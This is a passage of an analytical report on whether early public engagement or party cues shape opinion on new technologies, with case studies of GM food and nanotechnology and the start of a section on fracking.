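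Politicians read polls, so party cues may be a result of public opinion rather than its cause. Republican leaders, for example, may have turned against climate policy because their voters already disliked it. To test this, researchers need a panel survey that is already running when a party changes its position, but parties seldom announce such changes in advance.

For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed the same Danes before and after parties reversed their positions. They started the panel after the financial crisis, hoping that a party would switch. During 2010 and 2011, major parties, including the prime minister's, surprised observers by proposing first to halve a widely used unemployment benefit scheme and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. The panel had five waves, and the interviews before and after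 one of the two reversals were less than two months apart.

Slothuus and Bisgaard compared supporters of the parties that switched with similar people whose party had not. The comparison removes the effect of anything that reached both groups, such as bad economic news. Supporters of the switching parties moved about 15 percentage points further towards the cuts. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, so the parties weren't just expressing what their supporters already thought. In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, an earlier analysis of the same events, Slothuus and Petersen also found that opinion polarized along party lines.

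These results are hard to explain if parties only follow their supporters' opinions, though party leaders may have chosen cuts they expected their supporters to tolerate. The parties also gave reasons for the cuts, so part of the shift may be ordinary persuasion by a source people trust. Still, opinions shifted even though the schemes were familiar and many respondents had money at stake, so opinions about a technology that most people have barely considered should be easier to move.

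Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over Pocketbook* found a limit to the influence of party cues in an experiment on people with a personal stake in a policy. The cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier research, but they didn't lead people to go against their own interests. A party leader may therefore have less influence over someone who earns money from a technology or lives next to it.

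### What the signals view predicts

On this view, the date of the first workshop should predict very little about whether opinion on the four technologies divides. Opinion on GM food should divide by party only where parties took opposing sides, even though experts engaged the public late. Opinion on fracking should divide wherever parties fought over it, especially among people who follow politics. Opinion on nanotechnology should have stayed calm if politicians ignored it, whether or not the early dialogues achieved anything. Opinion on geoengineering should look calm until prominent politicians take it up and then divide quickly, and opinion on AI should do the same once legislators choose sides.

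The two views conflict most clearly over a technology that scientists discussed with the public early and politicians fought over later. Under the upstream view, opinion should stay fairly united, while under the signals view it should split. The predictions reverse for a technology that scientists discussed with the public late and parties left alone. The signals view would be hard to defend if party supporters moved apart before they had heard from any prominent figure or news coverage which side their group was on, or if they stayed together through years of loud partisan conflict.

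The argument from party and group signals is also less useful for understanding how opinion hardens without polarizing, because opposing cues can't explain why supporters of every party keep the same view. The reason must be something else, such as distrust of the companies that sell the technology.

Kahan thinks parents would have trusted their doctors about the HPV vaccine if they had heard from them before the partisan news. Supporters of upstream engagement also want people to hear from experts before campaigners, so both have a reason to act early. But in Kahan's account, who speaks matters more than the format of the meeting. An early event whose experts all seem to belong to one political camp could start the split it was meant to prevent.

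## Genetically modified food: public debate after the products

The best-known public debate on GM food, Britain's GM Nation?, took place in 2003, years after the first products went on sale. But scientists had met to discuss the underlying technique in 1975. Lay panels had also questioned experts about it in Denmark in 1987 and Britain in 1994, before most Europeans had seen a GM product in a shop.

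### Early meetings that few people remember

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to safely resume some recombinant DNA experiments they had voluntarily stopped. The alarm began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a colleague warned Berg about putting such genes anywhere near a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

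The meeting was early, but it wasn't public engagement. Brandt (2025) writes in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that it took place largely behind closed doors and narrowed the subject to laboratory safety, although people had been arguing since the 1960s about cloning and the genetic redesign of human beings. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Public debate followed anyway, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and court cases, though the dispute was about research, not food.

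In 1987, the Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, a meeting at which a lay panel questions experts and writes its own conclusions. The subject was gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme, so the conference may be one of the few early exercises that officials acted on.

It didn't come before the controversy, though. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s that led parliament to ban almost all releases of GM organisms in 1986. Parliament then paid for a campaign from 1987 to 1990 to teach citizens about gene technology, much as the deficit model would recommend, and relaxed the ban in 1991.

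None of this settled the argument. Borch and Rasmussen (2003), in *Debating the future of genetically modified plants*, found the Danish debate deadlocked between "sharply opposed fronts". They had trouble finding a campaign group willing to join their workshop, because the groups suspected the project of favouring GM crops. A supporter of early engagement could reply that parliament's funding decision concerned animals, so it did nothing for people who objected to crops. Borch and Rasmussen also describe a conflict among scientists, other experts and interest groups in which the public took little part, which does not show that the public itself was divided.

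The British conference of November 1994 fits the upstream idea better. According to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*, plant biotechnology had not yet attracted the press attention and public unease of later years. The first GM food, the Flavr Savr tomato, was only just arriving in America. Regulators there had approved it a few weeks before the panel first met, as Durant (1994) noted in *Science Consensus Conference*.

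The organizers advertised for volunteers and picked 16 at random from the 400 who replied, The Independent reported. The panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer. Over two weekends its members learned about the subject and settled on seven questions. They then questioned experts, including people from a seed company and Greenpeace, and wrote an eight-page report without outside help. The head of the research council that co-organized the event promised to take the findings into account in funding discussions, Times Higher Education reported. But it is hard to see what difference the panel made to the national argument that began about two years later.

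### How opposition grew between 1996 and 1999

The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* calls the arrival of GM tomato paste and cheese in British shops in the mid-1990s relatively uncontroversial. Shops labelled the paste, so shoppers who disliked the idea of GM food could buy another brand.

In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease, or BSE, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the government that had been wrong about beef was now telling people that GM food was safe.

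The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn. The American company Monsanto had engineered the beans to survive its weedkiller, and exporters mixed them with ordinary beans. Soya goes into many packaged foods, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating the GM beans or choose to avoid them, as they had been able to with the tomato paste.

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) lists the events that followed in Britain. In 1998, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and other scientists disputed the experiment in public well into 1999. The government began large field trials of how GM crops and their weedkillers affected farmland wildlife, and campaigners tried to destroy the crops. Retailers took the tomato paste off their shelves. From 1999, Denmark, France,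 Greece, Italy and Luxembourg voted together to block new approvals of GM crops, which amounted to a moratorium across the European Union.

Nobody had shown that GM food had injured anyone. But campaigners had been organizing since the 1980s, so they were ready when people began to doubt official assurances because of BSE and to resent the lack of choice over the soya. Levidow (2022) counts the protests, boycotts and media stunts as forms of public participation. By that definition, Europeans took part in the GM debate on a huge scale in these years, but experts hadn't organized this participation and didn't control the questions.

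Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, covered biotechnology six times between 1991 and 2005, with about 1,000 respondents in each member state. Rowe and colleagues note that opposition to GM food was nearing a peak in many countries in the late 1990s. Opposition was still high in the 2010 survey on biotechnology, when opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one and no member state had a majority in favour.

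### What happened at GM Nation?

In July 2002, the British government agreed to hold a national debate on GM crops, on the advice of a commission it had set up to consider the social side of farm biotechnology. Ministers wanted to know what ordinary people thought before deciding whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially. They also hoped to avoid the polarization of earlier arguments. Two expert reviews, one on the science and one on the economics, ran alongside the debate.

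According to Rowe and colleagues, the official evaluators, the organizers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people in November 2002 to find out which questions the public wanted to discuss. Eight of the workshops were for people with no previous involvement in the subject. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003 and included meetings open to anyone. Six were large, professionally run events that drew about 1,000 people in total. Local councils and similar bodies hosted about 40 more, and local groups organized over 600. The evaluators cite an estimate that 20,000 people attended the meetings. The organizers also collected 36,553 completed questionnaires, roughly half on paper and half through a website.

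The organisers expected the open meetings to attract people with strong views, so they recruited 77 other people to reflect the make-up of the population and put them in ten closed discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members looked into GM for themselves, using official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries. They filled in the same questionnaire at the start of each meeting.

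The volunteers were overwhelmingly hostile to GM food. McCarthy, a journalist, reported that 86 percent of questionnaires expressed unhappiness at the idea of eating it, and 93 percent agreed that profit drove the technology more than the public interest. Just over half of the volunteers did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. Coghlan (2003) reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. An industry body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the questionnaires, but the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this.

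The recruited groups were much less certain. They wanted more trials, firm regulation and clear benefits to society before anyone grew the crops, but most didn't want a permanent ban. They were also more willing than the volunteers to believe that GM crops might help poor countries. Both the recruits and the volunteers suspected that the government had already made up its mind, and people cited BSE as a reason to think officials might know too little or be too close to producers.

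After two weeks of reading and discussion, the recruited people worried more about nearly all the risks, although they had also become more convinced of the medical benefits. The steering board concluded that people's attitudes "harden" as they learn more about GM. If they are right, this counts against the hope that dialogue calms people down, and even more against the deficit model. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from 77 people and there was no comparison group that skipped the discussions. Coghlan adds that many relied on reports from interested parties. The shift also isn't hardening in the stricter sense, since these people had just changed their views after receiving new information.

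### What the wider public thought

The evaluators paid for a separate survey of 1,363 people, which the polling firm MORI carried out straight after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* sets the answers beside those from earlier polls, in percentages of British adults:

| | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support GM food | 31 | 22 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
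| Neither support nor oppose | 16 | 15 | 25 | 33 | 39 |
| Oppose | 50 | 58 | 56 | 46 | 36 |
| Strongly oppose (included above) | 26 | 37 | 30 | 25 | 17 |
| Don't know or no answer | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Opposition was already at 50 percent in December 1996, before the Pusztai affair and the crop trials. Campaign groups commissioned the first two polls, which used slightly different wording, so small differences from 2003 mean little. The more striking change came within 2003, when opposition fell by 20 points in about six months, and by the end half the respondents took no side. The debate may have made people reconsider, but the question in the last survey also came in the middle of a long questionnaire about risk, which could have made respondents more cautious about picking a side.

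People who took no side may still have cared about the issue. In the last survey, 51 percent said they were concerned about GM food. The figure was 37 percent a year earlier, but that question said "genetically engineered" and only 296 people answered it. In the last survey, about 85 percent also thought that we don't know enough about the long-term effects on health, yet 56 percent saw possible benefits for people in developing countries, and a majority said they had mixed feelings.

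Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the questionnaires from the debate with answers to equivalent questions in the survey. They found that the volunteers didn't represent the public, whose opinion was fragmented, with a lot of ambivalence as well as outright opposition. Anyone judging public opinion from the open meetings alone would therefore have badly misread it. By the marks of a hardened debate, British opinion in 2003 had not hardened, though campaigners' opinions plainly had.

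### How the evaluators judged the debate

The evaluators worked unpaid because the organizers had no money for them. They measured the debate against the organizers' aims, the participants' own ideas of a good event, and general standards that Rowe and Frewer had published in 2000. These standards include early involvement, representative participants and a real influence on policy.

The evaluators found the organizers' aims hard to use because many were too vague to measure, such as holding an "innovative" debate, and because they received the final list only after the first workshop.

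Participants enjoyed the workshops and the large meetings and generally thought them fair. But Rowe and colleagues found that the participants were more negative about GM food than the public was, that the organizers had too little time, and that the debate had only a minor influence. Later policy reflected other concerns, with no clear input from the debate's results. In March 2004, the government approved one GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, mainly because of the wildlife trials. The company behind the maize then withdrew it.

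ePolitix's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" and complained that it was underfunded. The budget was about £500,000. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues called the process innovative but found important flaws in it.

Bad timing was only part of the problem. The late date explains why so many committed opponents turned up, and probably why people suspected a decision had already been made. But a rushed schedule, a small budget and vague aims could have ruined an early debate too. The 1994 panel met at a much better time, and its effect on policy was no more visible.

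People also thought the debate was worth having. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon 2004) reports that 77 percent of respondents in the national survey said debates like this would be very or fairly useful for other new developments in science and technology. Late engagement didn't win the public over to GM food, but that doesn't mean people resented being asked.

### The United States: a gap without a party divide

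American farmers began planting GM soya and maize in the mid-1990s, and most Americans were soon eating food made from them. The United States held no equivalent of Britain's GM Nation? debate. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, observes that much American technology policy is made in Washington with little publicity, and that public hearings tend to attract organized groups with a stake in the result. If a technology needs early dialogue to stay out of party politics, GM food should have become a partisan issue in the United States.

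The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88 percent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. The 51-point gap was the widest on any issue in the study. GM food had been on sale for two decades without any demonstrated harm to consumers, but most American adults still did not share the scientists' view.

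But the disagreement did not follow party lines. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats, counting independents who leaned towards each party, thought GM food was worse for health than other food. On climate change, by contrast, the two parties' supporters were far apart. Priest blames press coverage of "dueling scientists" for polarizing opinion on GM food, and Americans did disagree about it, but the split was much the same within each party.

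The signals view predicts this, because neither party had made GM food its cause, but it doesn't explain why so many Americans in both parties distrusted the food. The persistent distrust after late and limited engagement fits the upstream view, but that view doesn't easily explain why the parties didn't split.

### Are opponents beyond persuasion?

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin argued in 2016 that much of the American opposition to GM food was immune to evidence. They surveyed a sample that matched the population in age, sex and income, and 64 percent opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. Scott and colleagues called this group moral absolutists and found that they reported more disgust at the thought of eating GM food than other opponents did.

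If that is right, nearly half of all Americans had a view of GM food that no safety study could change. This would be a clear case of opinion hardening even though the parties agreed.

Edward Royzman and colleagues have disputed this reading. They argue that someone convinced GM food is dangerous may agree to the statement without really imagining that the food could be safe. Such people care about consequences but don't believe the assurances of safety. They also argue that fear explains the opposition better than disgust does. This matters for engagement because a frightened person might change their mind if they came to trust the people doing the testing, while someone with an absolute moral objection would not.

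The British evidence from 2003 gives some support to the critics. Even among the volunteers at GM Nation?, who were far more hostile than the public, only just over half rejected GM crops under all circumstances, and nearly all the rest named conditions for accepting them. This evidence comes from another country and is 13 years older than the American figures, so it can't refute them. But it suggests that asking people what would change their minds gives a different picture from asking them to endorse a ban "no matter" what. Neither study followed people over time, so neither can show whether their opposition lasts.

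### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding genes from another species. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved new rules for gene-edited plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) explains that the law divides these plants into two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators confirm that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like any conventional plant. The second covers plants with more extensive changes, which stay under GM law and so still need a risk assessment and an authorization.

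At Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans fought over in the 1990s. Lawmakers instead talked about low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, which offer benefits to people other than seed companies. The rules take effect two years after the law enters into force, which means summer 2028 at the earliest.

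Lawmakers have clearly softened toward GM food, but the public may not have. In 2010, about two-thirds of Europeans told Eurobarometer they were worried about GM organisms in food. In the 2019 survey on food safety, 27 percent named GM ingredients as one of their main concerns. Much of that drop could come from a change in the question, because people rated each worry separately in 2010 but could choose no more than five from a list in 2019. GM food had probably become less pressing for many people, but someone who worries more about pesticides may still refuse to buy it.

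Only about a fifth of respondents in 2019 had heard of gene editing being used in food, so few had an opinion on it that could soften. Public opinion may depend largely on whether people come to see gene-edited plants as a new kind of breeding or as GM food under another name. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes them as a new kind of breeding. Critics describe them as GM food, as in a statement that appeared as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), which accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

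That complaint, like many in the 1990s, is about control and choice. Patents remain in dispute. Food from plants in the first category won't need a GM label, so shoppers who want to avoid it may be unable to identify it, as when the GM soya arrived in 1996.

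## Nanotechnology: public dialogue before most people had heard of it

The officials and scientists in charge of nanotechnology in the early 2000s had just watched the dispute over GM food and didn't want another one. Nanotechnology also had its own frightening scenario, "grey goo", which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in 1986. In it, microscopic robots copy themselves without limit and use up the natural resources that living things depend on.

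*Contradictory intent* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) lists the people who spread such fears. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that self-copying robots or superior artificial intelligence could threaten human survival. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) described nanotechnology running out of control. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign organization, published a critical report, which may have prompted Prince Charles to call for caution, and people began talking about grey goo again. Kearnes and colleagues note that the ETC Group wanted governments to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately.

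One scientist who served on the British academies' inquiry told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that Drexler's self-building machines were "purely science fiction", but also objected to claims that nanotechnology would cure cancer. The more ordinary worry was that a substance that is harmless in a solid block might be dangerous as tiny particles that people breathe in, because materials can change their chemical and electrical properties when their parts are smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Critics asked whether nanotechnology would be the next asbestos.

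### The American law of 2003

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003) required the US government to hold "regular and ongoing public discussions" about nanotechnology. The suggested formats were citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events, "as appropriate". The act also required a study of self-replicating machines and listed artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that researchers should consider.

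Fisher and Mahajan thought the law could be a radical change, because it allowed social concerns to influence research that was still under way. But they also found that its aims conflicted. Federal spending on nanotechnology had risen from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, and officials feared losing a race with other countries. The law authorized about $810 million more for the 2005 fiscal year and called for faster progress from laboratory to market. Agencies therefore had to speed up the technology while asking the public what it thought.

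Six days after the president signed the act, Philip Bond, a senior official at the US Department of Commerce, said the government had to address legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition". Bond wanted to engage the public to win acceptance. Fisher and Mahajan attribute the same motive to policymakers more generally, who remembered that public resistance had cost the nuclear industry and the makers of GM crops a great deal of money.

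### What the British dialogues found

In 2003, Britain's government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to conduct an inquiry into nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group that investigates companies, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe.

If that was the plan, it failed. The academies' working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and a member of an environmental organization. It took evidence from campaigners as well as industry and made 21 recommendations. It recommended, for example, that regulators treat the nanoscale form of a familiar material as a new chemical and that a public debate start early.

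Richard Jones, a physicist who advised Britain's research councils, describes what came next in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines. In the summer of 2005, a citizens' jury called Nanojury UK met for eight evenings in Halifax, a town in northern England, and questioned six witnesses from universities, industry and campaign groups. Cambridge University's nanoscience centre and Greenpeace UK jointly sponsored it, so neither side could easily accuse the other of rigging it. Nanodialogues followed in 2006 and 2007, with four exercises that each dealt with one use of nanotechnology or one setting for it. One was about a plan to clean polluted groundwater with nanoparticles.

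The Nanotechnology Engagement Group compared these exercises with others in Britain and abroad and published its findings in 2007 as *Democratic Technologies*. Participants expressed similar views across the exercises. They were excited about medicine and renewable energy, worried that some particles might be toxic, and wanted to know who would control the technology. The group also found that organizers were sometimes unclear about an exercise's purpose, and that some institutions that could have benefited from the results had no way to use them.

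*Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (2009), by Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, reports on four workshops held at the same time, two in Santa Barbara, California, and two in Cardiff, Wales. In each city, one group discussed energy and the other discussed health. People in both places talked more about benefits than risks, although the researchers had expected the countries to differ because Britain had been through mad cow disease and the GM dispute. Participants' views depended more on the use they were discussing than on the country they lived in, and they were much keener on energy than on health and human enhancement. The differences between countries were subtler and concerned matters such as trust in companies and governments.

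National outlook sometimes mattered more. *Converging citizens* compares dialogues in Britain and Brazil. The Brazilians were more positive about nanotechnology and more inclined to believe that science brings progress. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) summarizes a review of 18 projects in Europe and North America. People were enthusiastic in several of the projects, but in others they had mixed feelings that didn't fade as they learned more. These people also doubted that government and industry would look after the public's interests.

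### A dialogue that fed into a funding decision

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's university research, had to choose which medical uses of nanotechnology to support. It had a list of six topics from academics, doctors and industry. Before choosing, it paid for workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. In each city, 22 people chosen to reflect the population met twice, with scientists and research council staff in the room.

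The participants liked technologies that would help them take charge of their own health. They strongly favoured early diagnosis and also liked drugs that go straight to the diseased part of the body, with fewer side effects. They were uneasy about a device that would both diagnose an illness and release the treatment by itself, because the patient would have no say. The council's expert advisers then recommended funding research on diagnosis and drug delivery, the two topics the public had liked best.

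According to Soft Machines, the dialogue significantly influenced the decision. The advisers had also consulted scientists and doctors, so they might have picked the same topics anyway. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of officials asking lay people about research before deciding and then following their preferences. It fits the more cautious version of the upstream claim, that engagement helps only when somebody acts on it. But the decision was about which medical research to fund, and very few people outside the workshops would have noticed it.

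### An experiment in which information divided people

In surveys at the time, few people knew much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more favourable to it. Many commentators inferred that support would rise as more people learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on about 1,850 Americans in December 2006 and reported the results in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). A shorter account, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), appeared in print in *Nature Nanotechnology* in February 2009.

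About 1,500 participants read only two neutral sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. Another 350 or so read the same sentences and then two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The benefits paragraph mentioned stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The risks paragraph said that some particles might harm people who inhale them and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Neither paragraph quoted a politician, scientist or campaign group.

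Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or great. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), so the midpoint is 2.5.

They measured values on two scales. Twelve questions placed people between hierarchy, meaning respect for rank and established authority, and egalitarianism. Another 18 placed them between individualism and communitarianism, which puts the group's needs first. In earlier research, egalitarian communitarians had tended to take environmental and technological risks seriously. Hierarchical individualists had tended to dismiss those risks, because acknowledging them would justify restraints on business and challenges to authority. The table gives average scores.

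| | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information left the overall average unchanged because people with different values responded to it in opposite ways. Without it, egalitarian communitarians were more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, but by too little to mean much. With it, they were 0.24 points less favourable than hierarchical individualists.

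Kahan and colleagues also explain why the surveys had misled people. Among participants who received no information, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology can't have caused that. More likely, people who worry little about risk in general also tend to read about new technology.

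The effect is modest and smaller than its reputation suggests. The gap was 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and both groups still leaned slightly towards the benefits. The researchers compared many groups and used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier for a result to count as significant. Even so, the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not significant. The experiment also can't show whether anyone's new opinion would have lasted a week, because different people answered in each condition and each answered only once.

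### Why both sides cite the experiment

Supporters of early engagement read the result as a warning to start soon and prepare well. If people split as soon as they learn about a technology, someone should work out how to discuss it with people of different values before they hear about it some other way. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which helped pay for the research, drew roughly this conclusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports the project's view that every major nanotechnology funding programme should include money for communicating risks. The project also took part in a follow-up study of how a message's framing can worsen or ease the division.

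Those who think timing matters little point out that the participants were about as "upstream" as people can be. Over 80 percent of the larger group had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so they had no position to defend. The information was balanced, yet information of the same kind still pushed people with different values apart. Reaching people before they have an opinion therefore doesn't make them respond alike.

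The experiment doesn't fully support either reading. Participants read two paragraphs on a screen and couldn't question an expert or hear from a neighbour who disagreed. Because the information went only one way, the result counts against the deficit model but hardly tests dialogue. It also gives the signals school only partial support, because the groups diverged without any cue from a politician. That fits Kahan's theory of cultural cognition better than the idea that people wait for cues from their party leaders.

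Kahan and colleagues thought that people might polarize even more outside the laboratory, where they choose news that suits them. They thought nanotechnology could become divisive, as nuclear power had, though not inevitably. But most people never received the information that might have divided them.

### The French debate of 2009 and 2010

France made the most ambitious attempt at a national conversation. The government asked the National Commission for Public Debate to organize it. This independent body, which usually dealt with projects such as motorways and power lines, planned 17 public meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010.

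Protesters disrupted many of the meetings. The best-known group, Pièces et main d'œuvre, came from Grenoble, where the state had helped build a large nanotechnology research centre that opened in 2006. The protesters shouted speakers down, and the organizers cut some meetings short, cancelled others and continued part of the debate without an audience in the room. The group's slogan was that to take part is to accept. In its view, the government had already made the decision and funding had begun, so the meetings could only make people feel they had agreed.

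The protesters had a point about the order of events. The August 2009 law that promised the debate also set a goal of making companies declare the nanoparticles they produced or sold. Ministers had therefore decided to invest, and decided how to begin regulating, before anyone had asked the public. Priest wrote in 2009 that opponents of new technologies in general have a similar suspicion of engagement exercises, and may see them as a way of co-opting their position. Such opponents tend to stay away, but the French protesters came to stop the debate.

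The debate counts as early engagement by the standard set for the other cases, because most people still knew very little about nanotechnology and no mass movement opposed it. A supporter of upstream engagement might say it came too late, but it was late only for the research budget, not for public opinion. Even so, it failed, and a small group was able to keep most citizens from getting the discussion they had been promised.

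After France's dialogue collapsed, the French public still didn't turn against nanotechnology on anything like the scale of the GM dispute. This weakens the argument that dialogue kept Britain calm.

### Opinion stayed vague

Nanotechnology spread quickly into consumer products. The Shorenstein Center (2012) counted over 1,000 such products on the American market. But most buyers didn't know or care that their sunscreen or trousers contained nanomaterials.

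Terre Satterfield and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of public opinion on nanotechnology in North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009, and Pidgeon and colleagues report the results. In the 11 surveys that asked a comparable question, just over half of all respondents said they knew nothing at all about nanotechnology, though the share ranged from 25 to 71 percent. In seven of nine surveys, people who saw more benefit than risk outnumbered those who saw the opposite, but on average 44 percent weren't sure. Opinion had neither hardened nor polarized, and many respondents had barely formed one. They seemed to be judging "new technology" in general, which most of them thought was a good thing.

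The press gave them little reason to reconsider. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf tracked British and American coverage from 2000 to 2009 and found exceptionally few articles on health and environmental risks and many more on benefits. When journalists did report a risk, scientists had usually raised it, not campaigners. No accident or scandal was large enough to keep the subject in the news.

Nearly a decade later, public awareness of nanotechnology was still low, and the outcry that academics had expected had not happened. Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, writes that public awareness "never rose to the challenge, for good or for ill".

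### Why was there no second GM controversy?

Nerlich says nanotechnology escaped an outcry "despite of (or because of)" the engagement. The best evidence for "because of" concerns organizations rather than the general public. Greenpeace, the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups tried to stay in the discussion, in sharp contrast to what happened with biotechnology. Groups that had spent years talking to scientists and regulators about toxic particles had less reason to turn to sabotage, as some opponents of genetically modified crops had, and may have had some influence on the rules.

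But the dialogues can't have calmed a public that had never heard of them. PytlikZillig and Tomkins (2011) also found that researchers still didn't know which kinds of engagement worked best for which purposes.

A simpler explanation is that the products were dull. Nanotechnology arrived as slightly better sunscreens, tennis rackets and computer chips, from many companies in unrelated industries. Campaigners had no equivalent of Monsanto to blame and no single product to boycott. Buyers usually benefited, whereas the GM soya of 1996 had offered shoppers nothing. Food might have been different, since studies suggest that people are more sensitive about nanotechnology in food. Michael Siegrist and Carmen Keller also found in an experiment that labelling a product as containing nanomaterials made people think it riskier and less beneficial, but few shoppers ever saw such a label.

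The word "nanotechnology" also lost precision. Fisher and Mahajan describe how materials scientists and chemists started calling themselves nanotechnologists, partly, it seems, to attract funding, until the term covered work that had little in common except its scale. Jones, whom Nerlich quotes, thinks scientists are right to explain why their research deserves money, but he thinks the benefits they promise tend to inflate "to bubble proportions". Nerlich argues that when the excitement of 2003 to 2006 died down, nanotechnology also faded as a cultural idea, and pictures of particles replaced pictures of tiny robots.

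People kept using the technology without calling it nanotechnology. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 carry their genetic instructions in tiny fat particles that chemists call lipid nanoparticles. Americans split bitterly along party lines over those vaccines, but they rarely argued about the nanotechnology in them.

The signals school's explanation is that no major politician started a dispute over nanotechnology, so Republicans and Democrats had no cue to disagree. Fisher and Mahajan cite reports of broad support from both American parties, and the Bush administration spent more on nanotechnology than the Clinton administration had.

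All these explanations predict a calm public, so we can't tell from the calm which is right. Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Britain had a series of fairly successful dialogues and France had one that collapsed, but neither had a mass controversy. Both countries also had the same dull products, and in both the word "nanotechnology" was fading from use. The causes may also have worked together. If dialogue kept Greenpeace talking to scientists, newspapers had fewer protests to report, and fewer people heard of nanotechnology.

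Better data would have helped only a little. Few studies followed the same people over time, though Susanna Priest and colleagues ran one in South Carolina. Even a perfect study of this kind would mostly have shown that people still weren't thinking about nanotechnology. If a product had injured people, or a party leader had campaigned against the technology, researchers could have compared places that had held dialogues with places that hadn't, but nothing like that happened.

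## Fracking: consultation after drilling had begun

To frack a well, a company drills down to a layer of shale, turns the drill sideways and forces in water, sand and chemicals until the rock cracks. The sand holds the cracks open so that trapped oil or gas can flow up the well.

Drillers have used fracking since the 1940s, but they began using it on a large scale in long horizontal wells through shale only in the early 2000s. Fracking supplied 2 percent of American oil in 2000 and half by 2016, according to Gallup (2016). Drilling was already well under way in several states when fracking first drew wide national attention in 2010.

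### Private leases and old laws

American companies didn't need new legislation to frack. State agencies already issued permits for oil and gas wells, and many American landowners own the minerals under their land and can lease them privately to a driller. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) points out that leases generally came with non-disclosure agreements, so many of the people who knew most about living beside a well couldn't talk about it. In 2005 Congress had also exempted most fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act, which removed one obvious reason for a federal inquiry.

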